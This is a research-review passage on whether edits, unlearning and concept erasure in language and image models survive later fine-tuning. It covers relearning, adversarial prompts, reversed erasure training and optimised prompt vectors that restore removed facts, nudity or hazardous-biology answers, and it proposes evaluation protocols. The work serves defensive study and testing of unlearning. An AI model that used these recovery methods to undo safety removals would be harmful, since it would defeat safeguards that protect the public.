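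The lack of a penalty does not fully explain why edits are lost. In the linear theory, training does not change an edit that is orthogonal to the training data, so AlphaEdit's changes should remain after training on the data they were designed not to affect.

At least two explanations could reconcile the results with this argument. The common-sense questions may have used directions that AlphaEdit had not protected. Fine-tuning may also have changed earlier layers, and with them the vector *k* that represents the edited subject. The edit responds to the old *k*, so it would retrieve the new answer less reliably. Cheng and colleagues did not test either explanation. AlphaEdit was not always more fragile, since both methods lost 14.57 points after LoRA with 1,000 edits on GPT-J.

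### Edited facts and facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 unedited facts that the model already knew. They chose only facts on which the original model was confident. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and MALMEN, which, like MEND, uses a second network to calculate the changes.

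Researchers trained edited versions of GPT-2 XL further on web text, on other facts from CounterFact, on classifying film reviews, or on following instructions. The edits had already reduced the model's accuracy on known facts from 100% to about 80%, and it stayed near 80% after all four kinds of training. Accuracy on the edited facts was 100% before the further training but generally ended lower than accuracy on the known facts.

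The size of the difference depended on the edit method and the training data. Facts edited with ROME or MEMIT survived worst after training on web text, film reviews and instructions. But after training on other CounterFact facts, ROME's edits survived best. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the sentence format used in the edit, so training in the same format helps preserve it. A model learns its original facts from many different phrasings, which may make them more durable.

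They repeated the instruction training on Llama3-8B:

| Edit method | Edited facts retained | Known facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The instruction training lowered the score on MALMEN's edited facts by about 18 points but barely changed the score on the known facts. The edited facts still seem as durable as the known ones because the known facts had already fallen to about 80% before that training.

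Freezing the edited layer helped preserve the edits. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and Wen and Zhang edited one near the start. When they trained only the layers after the fortieth, the edited facts survived as well as facts the model already knew. They also trained five layers at a time, and the edits survived worst when those five were centred on the edited layer.

Cheng and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result, that training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 removed more edits than training all layers. With 100 AlphaEdit edits, edit success was 72% after training the unedited layers and 98% after training all layers. With 1,000 edits, the figures were 60.30% and 90.55%. But both all-layer figures are identical to those for GPT2-XL after DoRA in the paper's main table, which lists 61.00% and 56.90% for Llama 2. The all-layer figures therefore seem likely to come from the wrong model.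 If they do, training fewer layers preserved slightly more edits, which would resolve the apparent contradiction.

### What replaces a lost answer

Cheng and colleagues' CounterFact results don't show whether the model went back to giving the old answers. An edit succeeds in those tests if the new answer is more probable than the old one. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2, success fell from 99.1% to 52.4% after LoRA, so the new answer was no longer more probable than the old one for almost half of the facts. But the model may have given neither answer in those cases. If the new answer has a probability of 1%, the old one 2% and a third answer 50%, the edit counts as failed, but the model gives the third answer.

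Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning an edited model can bring back the old answer or produce a different one. They edited one model to say that an Indian television programme came from Poland, and after fine-tuning it answered "India" again. In another edit, they changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". They observe that when an edit is lost, a more common word of the same kind often replaces it, but they do not count how often the old answer returns.

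Wen and Zhang made 50 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and fine-tuned each edited model on web text. They sorted the model's possible next words into the new answer, the old answer, related terms and everything else, and tracked the average probability of each group. The new answer's probability started above 99% and fell quickly. Most of the lost probability went to related terms, while the old answer's probability stayed low.

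One edit concerned the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The original model gave Microsoft a probability of 25.8% and Nokia 20.1%. The edit raised Apple's probability to 99.2%. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the most probable answers were Intel at 24.7%, Nokia at 14.7% and Google at 8%. Microsoft was not among the top three at any reported point after the edit.

This is the most direct evidence that losing a new answer differs from regaining the old one, but the choice of training data may have exaggerated the difference. To avoid contradicting the edits, Wen and Zhang removed any text that contained the old answer or the main words of the prompt. Training on text that never mentions Microsoft could itself make "Microsoft" less likely, much as training on images without a deer label lowers a classifier's deer score. Ordinary repair data would include such text, so old answers might return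 more often.

Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the models' internal activity much more than the edits had, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edits' effect. This also suggests that fine-tuning does not simply reverse an edit. Such a change can disrupt the new answer without restoring the old one.

### Old answers that remain in the weights

Wen and Zhang take the low probability of the old answer as a sign that ROME erases it well. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They looked for a small set of weights in the edited layer that would restore old answers when set to zero. For ROME, they chose the set using 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others, so the set could not simply have stored the test answers.

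On GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the old answer more probable than the new one for 82% of the unseen edits. The model's top answer matched the original model's in 77% of cases, compared with 1% right after the edit. Across three models edited with ROME or MEMIT, the match rate ranged from 60% to 78%. Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit adds a strong signal, which later attention layers amplify, and that this suppresses the old answer without deleting it.

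Zeroing the weights also repaired some of the collateral damage. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.80 to 44.51, and zeroing the weights lowered it to 25.68. The recovered fraction is about 0.7 for capability and 0.77 for the target, the latter measured by matches with the original top answer. Holmov and colleagues designed the change to restore old answers, so an ordinary repair would not necessarily do the same. On Llama 3.2, where ROME had done little damage, the change made perplexity slightly worse.

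Old answers can also return without further changes to the edited model's weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 edited facts to train a short sequence of vectors to place before a question. On 1,000 other edited facts, the vectors restored the original model's top answer about 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A version made of ordinary text tokens did so 49% of the time.

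Some of this recovery may have causes other than undoing the edit. The same vectors also improve recall in general, raising unedited models' accuracy from 35.8% to 55.1%. They may also encourage plausible guesses, such as "French" as the mother tongue of someone with a French name. Giving the same vectors to a model that had never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes.

Other repairs could reverse an edit by removing its largest effects on the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) restored original outputs by removing the dominant patterns in an edited weight matrix, without access to the original weights. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reversed chosen edits and kept others with a related method, which had little effect on general performance.

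An old answer can also remain alongside the new one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, then fine-tuned them on sentences giving new answers. The models stopped giving the old answers, but often still said yes when asked whether an old answer was correct. They also said yes to the new answer. In a separate experiment, training on unrelated facts greatly reduced the models' ability to state the facts they had learned but did less harm to their ability to confirm those facts. Davidson and colleagues did not train the updated models further, so it is unclear whether the models would have started giving the old answers again.

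## Image generators fine-tuned after a concept is erased

Developers also edit image generators so that they stop drawing a particular person, character, style or kind of object. If the erased concept returns, it is visible in the images, and a classifier can count how often it appears. As with edited facts, researchers in most studies fine-tuned the models to teach them something new, usually on images that left out the erased concept.

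### Three ways to erase a concept

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image remains. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the image. All the experiments on erased concepts below use versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model.

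Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, sort erasure methods into three families. Guidance-based methods train the network to steer away from the concept. Let ε(*c*) be the original network's prediction for a prompt that names the concept, and ε(∅) its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference between them is what naming the concept contributes. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the edited network to respond to the same prompt with

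ε(∅) − η[ε(*c*) − ε(∅)],

where η sets the strength. Asking for the concept then pushes the image away from it.

Attention-based methods, such as Forget-Me-Not, weaken the concept by changing how the cross-attention layers respond to it. Closed-form methods calculate new cross-attention weights without gradient training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, can make a celebrity's name act like the words "a person". Some methods mix approaches, such as MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning.

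### Fine-tuning on other people and objects

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned the models, normally for 1,000 steps, on other material of the same type. After erasing the celebrities, for example, they used 250 images of ten other celebrities.

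They scored the results with a celebrity detector, two image classifiers for objects and unsafe content, and a model that answered questions about whether Iron Man was in the picture. These are the percentages of images that showed the target, before and after fine-tuning:

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
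| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The detector recognises more than 99% of celebrity images from the original model. If we take 99% as the original score, the recovered fraction for celebrities is 0.95 with ESD, 0.70 with EraseDiff and 0.37 with MACE. Some of the final scores are high because the edit had failed to remove the concept. After SalUn, for example, the model still drew the erased objects 83% of the time before any fine-tuning.

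Retraining Stable Diffusion without the target concept would cost too much, so there is no retrained model to compare against. This matters least for the celebrities, because pictures of ten other people cannot teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. His face must have come from information left in the weights. It matters more for unsafe content, where fine-tuning might raise the score just by making the model better at drawing people and scenes.

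The fine-tuning images had a lot in common with the targets, although Suriyakumar and colleagues call them seemingly unrelated. The training captions for celebrities included "A portrait of" followed by a name, and so did the test prompts. Shared sentence structure encouraged benign relearning in text models, so it may have contributed here.

Erased concepts partly returned after little training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 images brought the detector's score to 12%. With ESD, concepts returned much more strongly when more were erased at once, which Suriyakumar and colleagues link to the harder erasure task. The number of concepts made no noticeable difference with the other six methods.

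Erasure with UCE was robust even when fine-tuning updated all the weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because UCE redirects the concept's name directly to a more general concept. However, UCE did little against unsafe content, which has no single name to redirect.

### Erased objects in other pictures

Erased objects sometimes appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. For example, after MACE had erased cars and other objects from a model and the model was trained further, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car.

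Suriyakumar and colleagues counted such cases over 2,000 prompts for retained objects, leaving out any prompt that had produced an erased object before fine-tuning. The rate was highest with SDD, at 0.77% after erasing five kinds of object. It reached 0.40% with MACE, 0.37% with UCE and 0.02% with ESD. They found no cases with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff.

These rates are low and vary widely between runs, and a method with no cases in 2,000 prompts could still have a true rate of about 0.15%. The three methods with no cases also did not resist return in general. When the prompt named an erased object, models edited with EraseDiff drew it 99.5% of the time after fine-tuning. UCE, by contrast, had a few unprompted appearances but almost no return when the prompt named the object.

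### The overlap bound

To explain the return, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a linear diffusion model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix *W*. Each noisy image is √α times a clean image plus √(1 − α) times random noise. Let *C* be the directions that carried the erased concept, and suppose that erasure has removed everything *W* produced along them. Let *S* be the directions spanned by the gradients from the new training data. The size of the gradient within *C* is then at least

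2√(1 − α) × √γ,

where γ measures the overlap between *S* and *C*. If each consists of one direction, γ is the cos²θ of the earlier linear illustration. With cos θ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the gradient is at least 0.85.

A second bound gives the minimum resulting change in the weights. It divides the gradient by a quantity proportional to αλ + 1 − α, where λ is the largest variance of the new training images along *C*. When α is 0.9, reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the minimum change about nine times as large for the same gradient. A small gradient can therefore cause a large change in directions along which these images vary little.

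Suriyakumar and colleagues' proof guarantees some return only if no direction in *S* is at right angles to *C*, although they conclude that some return is inevitable whenever *S* and *C* overlap at all. γ depends on the direction in *S* that overlaps least with *C*, so a single direction at right angles to *C* makes γ zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. *S* always contains such a direction when it has more dimensions than *C*.

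A lemma in the paper implies that the gradient along each erased direction in this model is exactly 2√(1 − α), whatever the new images contain, so the overlap does not determine the gradient. The added noise covers every direction, so the model has to relearn to remove noise along *C*. If the new images have no content along *C*, the model learns to remove everything there, which would not bring the concept back. A change in the weights along *C* therefore does not prove that the model can draw the concept again.

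*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses overlap to bound the damage that robust erasure must do to related concepts. That bound does not limit how much of the erased concept returns after fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog

Li and colleagues define *erasure persistence* as whether a model still suppresses the erased concept after fine-tuning on unrelated data. They propose measuring it alongside the initial success of the erasure and the quality of other images.

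Researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on four images of one dog. They repeated this with LoRA, with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few images, and with Custom Diffusion, which updates a limited set of weights. They tested the models with ordinary prompts and with adversarial ones, which an attacker has optimised to get around the erasure.

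These are the percentages of prompts that produced the target before and after DreamBooth training:

| Method | Gun, ordinary | Gun, adversarial | Nudity, ordinary | Nudity, adversarial | Van Gogh, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 28 → 54 | 86 → 89 | 2 → 2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 64 → 70 | 52 → 83 | 94 → 95 | 32 → 40 |
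| SPM | 22 → 24 | 60 → 68 | 44 → 58 | 92 → 94 | 42 → 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 2 → 30 | 12 → 77 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 12 → 14 | 38 → 38 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 | 0 → 4 |

Co-Erasing, which uses example images as well as text, erased nudity almost completely at first, but fine-tuning on the dog pictures removed much of its resistance to adversarial prompts. ResAlign, which simulates later fine-tuning during erasure, was less affected. SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method.

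Most of the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a two-point change may come from a single image. The nudity detector also counts bare feet, armpits and bellies, so some of the rise may come from harmless pictures.

In most cases, the erased concepts returned much less on ordinary prompts than in the celebrity experiment. This may be because the dog pictures had less in common with the erased concepts or because training was shorter, but no experiment tests these explanations separately.

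The fine-tuning did not clearly repair the models. Images from all seven models with guns erased matched their captions slightly better afterward, but six of the models scored worse on a standard measure of realism. An erased concept can therefore return even when general image quality does not improve.

### Changing where the edit falls

SHACE is meant to keep erased concepts from returning by restricting which weights the erasure can change. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects, such as cats and backpacks, and identified the 30 attention heads whose output changed least. After erasure and then fine-tuning, these heads gave output closer to the original model's than other heads did. SHACE keeps their weights fixed during erasure, so that the edit changes other parts of the network.

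With no heads protected, fine-tuning raised the gun score on ordinary prompts from 0% to 34%. With the 30 most stable heads protected, it rose from 0% to 6%. Protecting 30 random heads (2% to 4%) or the 30 least stable (0% to 4%) worked about as well, so restricting the edit seems to matter more for keeping the concept erased than choosing stable heads. Protecting the most stable heads did help against adversarial prompts, where the final score was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable.

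Models edited with SHACE still learned to draw the dog as well as the original model, so their resistance does not come from blocking new learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee if someone trains directly on the erased concept.

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) use a version of the orthogonal edit from the linear theory. They train an erased model further, but remove from each update the part that lies along directions active for visually similar concepts. They tested golf balls and Van Gogh's style, fine-tuning in ten stages on concepts less and less related to the erased one. They counted a concept as back when a classifier found it in at least 30% of images and a second score, for how well the images matched the prompt, was close to the original model's.

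After one version of ESD erased golf balls, they returned at the second stage. The extra training delayed this to the fifth stage when the protected directions came from objects that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, but only to the third when they came from other sports balls. Visual similarity mattered more than shared category, at least for golf balls. For Van Gogh, the classifier's highest score fell from 71.4% to 28.6%. Aladawi and colleagues call this complete protection, but 28.6% is only just below their threshold.

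Some erased models needed no extra protection. Fine-tuning did not bring back either target in models erased with Receler, which adds small trained modules to the network, or Van Gogh's style in models erased with UCE. *The Illusion of Unlearning*, which introduced the staged test, reports that erased concepts return even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. The later results show that whether a concept returns depends on the erasure method and the target.

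### Fine-tuning on the erased concept itself

Training aimed at the target restores much more. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to bring them back in two ways. One was DreamBooth training on images of the object. The other reversed ESD's training rule, so that the prompt pushed the image towards the concept. A classifier scored the results:

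| Erasure | Original | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% (1.02) | 47.0% (0.63) |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% (0.59) | 58.3% (0.74) |

The figures in brackets are recovered fractions. In a timing test on one object, each method took under seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Almost no erased objects had returned after UCE when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on other objects, so resistance to ordinary fine-tuning does not mean that a concept is hard to restore. Liu and Zhang go further and argue that the erased concepts were still in the models. The DreamBooth results are weak evidence for this, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models subjects they have never seen. For artistic styles, DreamBooth raised the average score after ESD to 0.666, three times the original score of 0.219, so the training must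 have added something new.

The text suggests that the erased model supplied its own training signal in the reversed-ESD experiment, but the formula could also mean that the signal came from the original model. In that case, the erased model could have copied the concept from the original, and the result would be weaker evidence.

Erasure methods also differ in how well they withstand later training on the erased concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports the effect of 100 steps of LoRA training on Van Gogh images after six erasure methods. With AdvUnlearn, the share of test images free of his style fell from 92% to 72.5%. With CeFlune, the paper's own method, it fell from 99% to zero. The paper presents this reversibility as potentially useful if a developer later wants to restore the concept.

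### One deletion can undo another

Return can also happen without a separate round of fine-tuning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted individual face photographs from a diffusion model one after another, using retained images to protect its other abilities. They then checked whether photographs that the model had forgotten at first were recoverable again at the end. These are the percentages that came back:

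| Method | After 50 deletions | After 300 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| FU | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 49.8% |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 52.3% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 53.9% |
| LASTING | 0% | 3.1% |

Each deletion updates the same weights, so it can disturb earlier deletions much as a repair pass can. Kim and colleagues searched for slightly altered versions of each deleted photograph that the model could still denoise easily. The more the search reduced the model's error, the more likely the photograph was to return. Developers can measure this warning sign immediately, although the correlations were moderate (0.36 to 0.53).

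LASTING, their own method, repeats this search during each deletion and trains the model to forget the altered version it finds. A developer who deletes images on request would need to recheck earlier deletions after each new one, because a test run right after the first deletion cannot detect whether the images return later.

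## How to test whether a repair brought the target back

A developer who has edited and repaired a model needs to know how much of the target came back, and whether it came from something the edit left in the weights. Few studies so far have taken all the measurements this requires.

### The runs to compare

The basic scores come from testing the original, edited and repaired models on capability and on the target. The developer should also test copies saved during the repair, to choose a stopping point. It is safer to choose the copy using half of the target questions and report results on the other half, since a copy can score low on one set by chance.

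These scores show whether the target rose. To find out why, the developer repeats the repair with one thing changed:

| Run | Starting model | Repair data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | Edited model | As planned | Measure the rise in capability and target |
| Reference run | Model retrained without the forget set | As planned | Measure the rise in a model that never learned the target |
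| Random-edit run | Original model after a random edit of equal size | As planned | Check whether any damage and repair would lower and raise the target score |
| Screened run | Edited model | No examples of the target | Check whether the target returns when the data cannot teach it |

For pruning, a random edit of equal size deletes the same number of neurons from the same layers. For other edits, it adds noise that moves each layer's weights as far as the real edit did. Chen and colleagues' noise experiment showed that edits of equal size can do unequal damage, so it is worth adding a second random edit, scaled to reduce capability as much as the real one. If the target score falls just as much after that edit and recovers just as much after repair, the target test is probably measuring a general ability to answer.

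The developer should replace the examples left out of the screened run, so that the model gets the same number of training steps, and should not use a teacher that still has the target. If the target returns in the main run but not in the screened run, the network probably relearned it from the repair data. If it returns in both, either the edit left it in the weights or the screened data still contain information about it, and the developer needs the reference run to tell which.

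### Recovery and generalisation

A network's target score can rise through recovery, which depends on earlier learning, or through generalisation, which can occur even if the network never learned the target. Atkins and Murre (1998) separated the two in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* by retraining three-layer networks on part of what they had once learned and tracking the weights. In networks with hidden units, performance on the items left out of retraining recovered even without generalisation. Across different learning conditions, the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards the values they had after the original learning.

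Generalisation can be large in tests of language models. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, into multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although it had never learned the answers and so could not have been recovering them. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark, and practice with the format may also have helped. In a test of an unlearned model, the same rise would look as if the removed knowledge had returned.

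The reference run allows a correction:

reference-adjusted return = (rise in the edited model's target score) − (rise in the reference's target score under the same repair)

The cases in this table are invented. The original model scores 90% on the target in all three.

| Invented case | Edited model, before → after repair | Reference, before → after repair | Raw rise | Adjusted return | Final gap |
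|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% → 60% | 32% → 61% | 30 points | 1 point | −1 point |
| B | 30% → 60% | 32% → 36% | 30 points | 26 points | 24 points |
| C | 10% → 35% | 32% → 36% | 25 points | 21 points | −1 point |

In both A and B, the repair restored half of the points that the edit removed. In A, the reference gained almost as much, so the repair data can account for nearly all of the rise. In B, the reference gained only 4 points, so the other 26 probably came from something the edit left in the weights. The raw scores alone would suggest that the repair reinstated the target in both cases.

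Case C shows why it is useful to report the final gap as well, which is the edited model's score minus the reference's after repair. It equals the gap before repair plus the adjusted return. Here the edit pushed the target score 22 points below the reference, and repair closed that gap without going past it. Random relabelling did something similar to typical airplanes in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments. An adjusted return of 21 points would be misleading on its own, because the repaired model does no better on the target than a model that never learned it.

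Both measures become unreliable near the ends of the scale. For example, a reference that already scores 95% cannot gain 30 points, no matter what the repair data contain.

### A reference that also improves

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) applied this measure, which they call leakage, to knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a vector and uses the vectors to score how believable a triple is. In TransE, one of three such models in the study, a triple is believable if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector.

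Fazel and colleagues used several unlearning methods to delete 10% of the training facts from a graph with 14,541 entities. They then trained the resulting models further on retained facts and on true facts that none of the models had seen, but on none of the deleted facts. The retrained reference received the same further training and was bound to recover some of the deleted facts, because facts in a graph help to predict one another.

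They measured knowledge by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks the possible answers to an incomplete triple and scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. These scores are then averaged over all the facts. They tried 48 versions of the further training, with different data and learning rates. For each unlearning method, they used half of the 1,000 deleted facts to find the version that caused the most leakage, and reported results on the other half at the point where leakage peaked. This worst case is the right one for a developer who releases a model that others will train. A developer with a fixed repair plan needs the scores for that plan.

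These are the results for TransE:

| Unlearning method | Rise in the unlearned model | Rise in the reference | Leakage | Leakage as a share of the knowledge to be erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.0789 | 0.0351 | 0.0437 | 76% |
| ZeroFisher | 0.0933 | 0.0192 | 0.0741 | 129% |
| KAU | 0.0634 | 0.0419 | 0.0215 | 37% |

The last column divides leakage by the difference between the original model and the reference before the further training. The reference's rise varies between methods because each has its own worst case. For KAU, which Fazel and colleagues propose, about two-thirds of the raw rise also occurred in the reference, so the raw figure would have made the leakage look almost three times as large as it was. ZeroFisher's results differed greatly between runs.

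Leakage can look larger or smaller depending on the denominator. With TransH, another embedding model, KAU's leakage was 0.0211, or 72% of the knowledge to be erased. Fazel and colleagues also measure what share of its own loss each model regains, and on that measure KAU exceeded the reference by only 6.6 percentage points. The published figures imply that KAU began about 0.014 below the reference on these facts and ended about 0.007 above it. Most of its leakage therefore reversed excessive forgetting, as in case C.

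The reference varies from one training run to the next. When Fazel and colleagues retrained it twice more, KAU's leakage on TransH was 0.0211, 0.0127 and 0.0167 with the three references. A developer with only one reference could mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the repair.

They traced the return by building hybrid models, which took one group of vectors from the model after further training and the rest from the model before it. In TransE, taking only the vectors of entities that appear in deleted facts from the later model reproduced between 95% and 105% of the rise. To delete a fact, an unlearning method moves the vectors of its two entities, which also damages other facts about them. Further training repairs those facts by moving the vectors back, which also brings back the deleted fact. Keeping familiar facts out of the training doesn't prevent this, since GraphDPO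 still showed 68% of its earlier leakage when the training used only facts that no model had seen.

KAU uses the tangent kernel to predict how further training will move the vectors, then adjusts the edit so that the fact stays forgotten after that movement. In the linear version of the theory, the share of an edit that survives along a given direction is

σ/(λ + σ),

where λ measures how strongly that direction affects the scores of the facts in the later training, and σ is smaller when the training is longer. If λ is nine times σ, a tenth of the edit survives. If λ is a ninth of σ, nine-tenths survives. KAU leaked between 46% and 63% less than the better of the two existing methods on this graph, and between 50% and 82% less on a larger one.

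### How fast a model relearns

Some tests retrain an unlearned model on the target itself and measure how quickly it learns. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's excess error during this retraining:

delay = sum over steps *t* = 0 to *K* of (error after *t* steps − error of a model fully trained on the forget set)

Suppose two models each start with an excess error of 0.8. If one halves its excess at every step, its delay approaches 1.6, while if the other loses a tenth of its excess at every step, its delay approaches 8. A test before retraining would give both models the same score, even though the first is much easier to teach.

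The delay also depends on where the model starts. A third model that starts at 1.6 and halves its excess at every step learns at the same rate as the first, but its delay is 3.2, twice as long. For plain gradient descent on a convex error function, Tran and Woo prove that the delay cannot exceed the starting excess multiplied by the condition number, which is the ratio of the error surface's largest curvature to its smallest. An edit can therefore lengthen the delay just by doing more damage. In their tests on small photographs, SalUn had a long delay, but after it unlearned a random 30% of the data, its scores differed from the retrained model's by 11.5 points on average. One of their methods, which adds noise to the weights, differed by 2.4 points.

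A model can also produce less of the target and still relearn it sooner. Adding this noise to the concept-erasure method ESD cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but the delay also fell slightly, from 538 to 524. Tran and Woo used a different training algorithm, Adam, for this test, and suggest that this affected the result.

Retraining data contain the target, which ordinary repair data need not, so fast relearning doesn't show that repair brings the target back. In Chang and colleagues' deer experiment, repair on the retained classes restored almost no ability to recognise deer. Once the data included deer, both the unlearned network and the reference learned the class within an epoch. Fast relearning suggests leftover knowledge only if the reference takes clearly longer.

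### Reviving a class without its images

The source-free test by Dehghani and colleagues, described earlier, retrains only the last layer of a classifier, using synthetic feature vectors. The test uses no real images, so the network cannot have relearned the forgotten class from them. Mathematically, one training step on the synthetic vectors should, on average, make real examples of the class easier to recognise if the synthetic vectors point in roughly the same direction as the real ones.

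The result is a relearning score that combines two numbers between 0 and 1. *P* is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the retained classes, and *G* is any gain on the forgotten class:

score = 2*PG*/(*P* + *G*)

For DELETE on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on the retained classes fell from 95.0% to 90.8%, while accuracy on the forgotten class rose from zero to 95.2%. That makes *P* about 0.96, *G* about 0.95 and the score about 0.96. For the retrained reference, *P* is 0.97 and *G* is 0.33, which gives a score of 0.49. The difference of about 0.47 is the evidence of leftover structure. The reference's score looks high for a network that recovered only a third of the class because a *P* close to 1 raises the score.

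The paper calculates the difference class by class, which matters because the reference's recovery ranged from 12.2% for one CIFAR-10 class to 54.1% for another. A score of zero is weak evidence that a class is gone. The score was zero when DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, but 0.28 when it removed ten. When several classes are missing, the test relies on guessing which synthetic vector belongs to which class, and a wrong guess can hide what remains.

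The test detects whether the features could still support the class, not whether ordinary repair on retained images would revive it.

### Scores that mislead

Question format can decide the result. A multiple-choice test can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D or to the text of each answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on retained data and tested them on hazardous biology. Accuracy returned to about the original level when they scored the letters, but not when they scored the text, particularly after negative preference optimisation. In another test, they placed an optimised prompt before each question, and the model scored 53.9% by letters and 26.3% when it wrote out its answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They recommend reporting results in every format.

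The order of the options can also matter. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* that unlearned models for images and text answered 25% of forgotten science questions after the options were reordered, compared with 6% for the reference.

An optimised prompt can itself supply the answers to a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and that 1,430 bits are enough to encode the right choice for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. To test this, they optimised a prompt on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the test. The same prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Testers can avoid this problem by using the same fixed questions at every stage and keeping them out of the repair data.

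Accuracy on the forgotten material is a poor measure by itself. Dehghani and colleagues note that accuracy on a forgotten class can rise because the network has started applying that label to other images. A test on retained classes would catch this. Matching the reference model's accuracy is not enough either. Among Khan and colleagues' models that still performed well on retained data, unlearning moved 78% of them closer to the reference in their scores but 94% of them further from it in their internal activity. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports a similar problem when comparing models' full output distributions. None of the unlearning methods tested produced a model equivalent to the reference, and many left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

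If the edit or the repair has trained the network never to output a class, accuracy on that class can stay at zero even if the features still encode it. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), three versions of unlearning all reached zero accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but the class was still highly recoverable from the features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also finds that output scores can overstate the success of unlearning. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), comparing features instead of outputs changed the ranking of methods.

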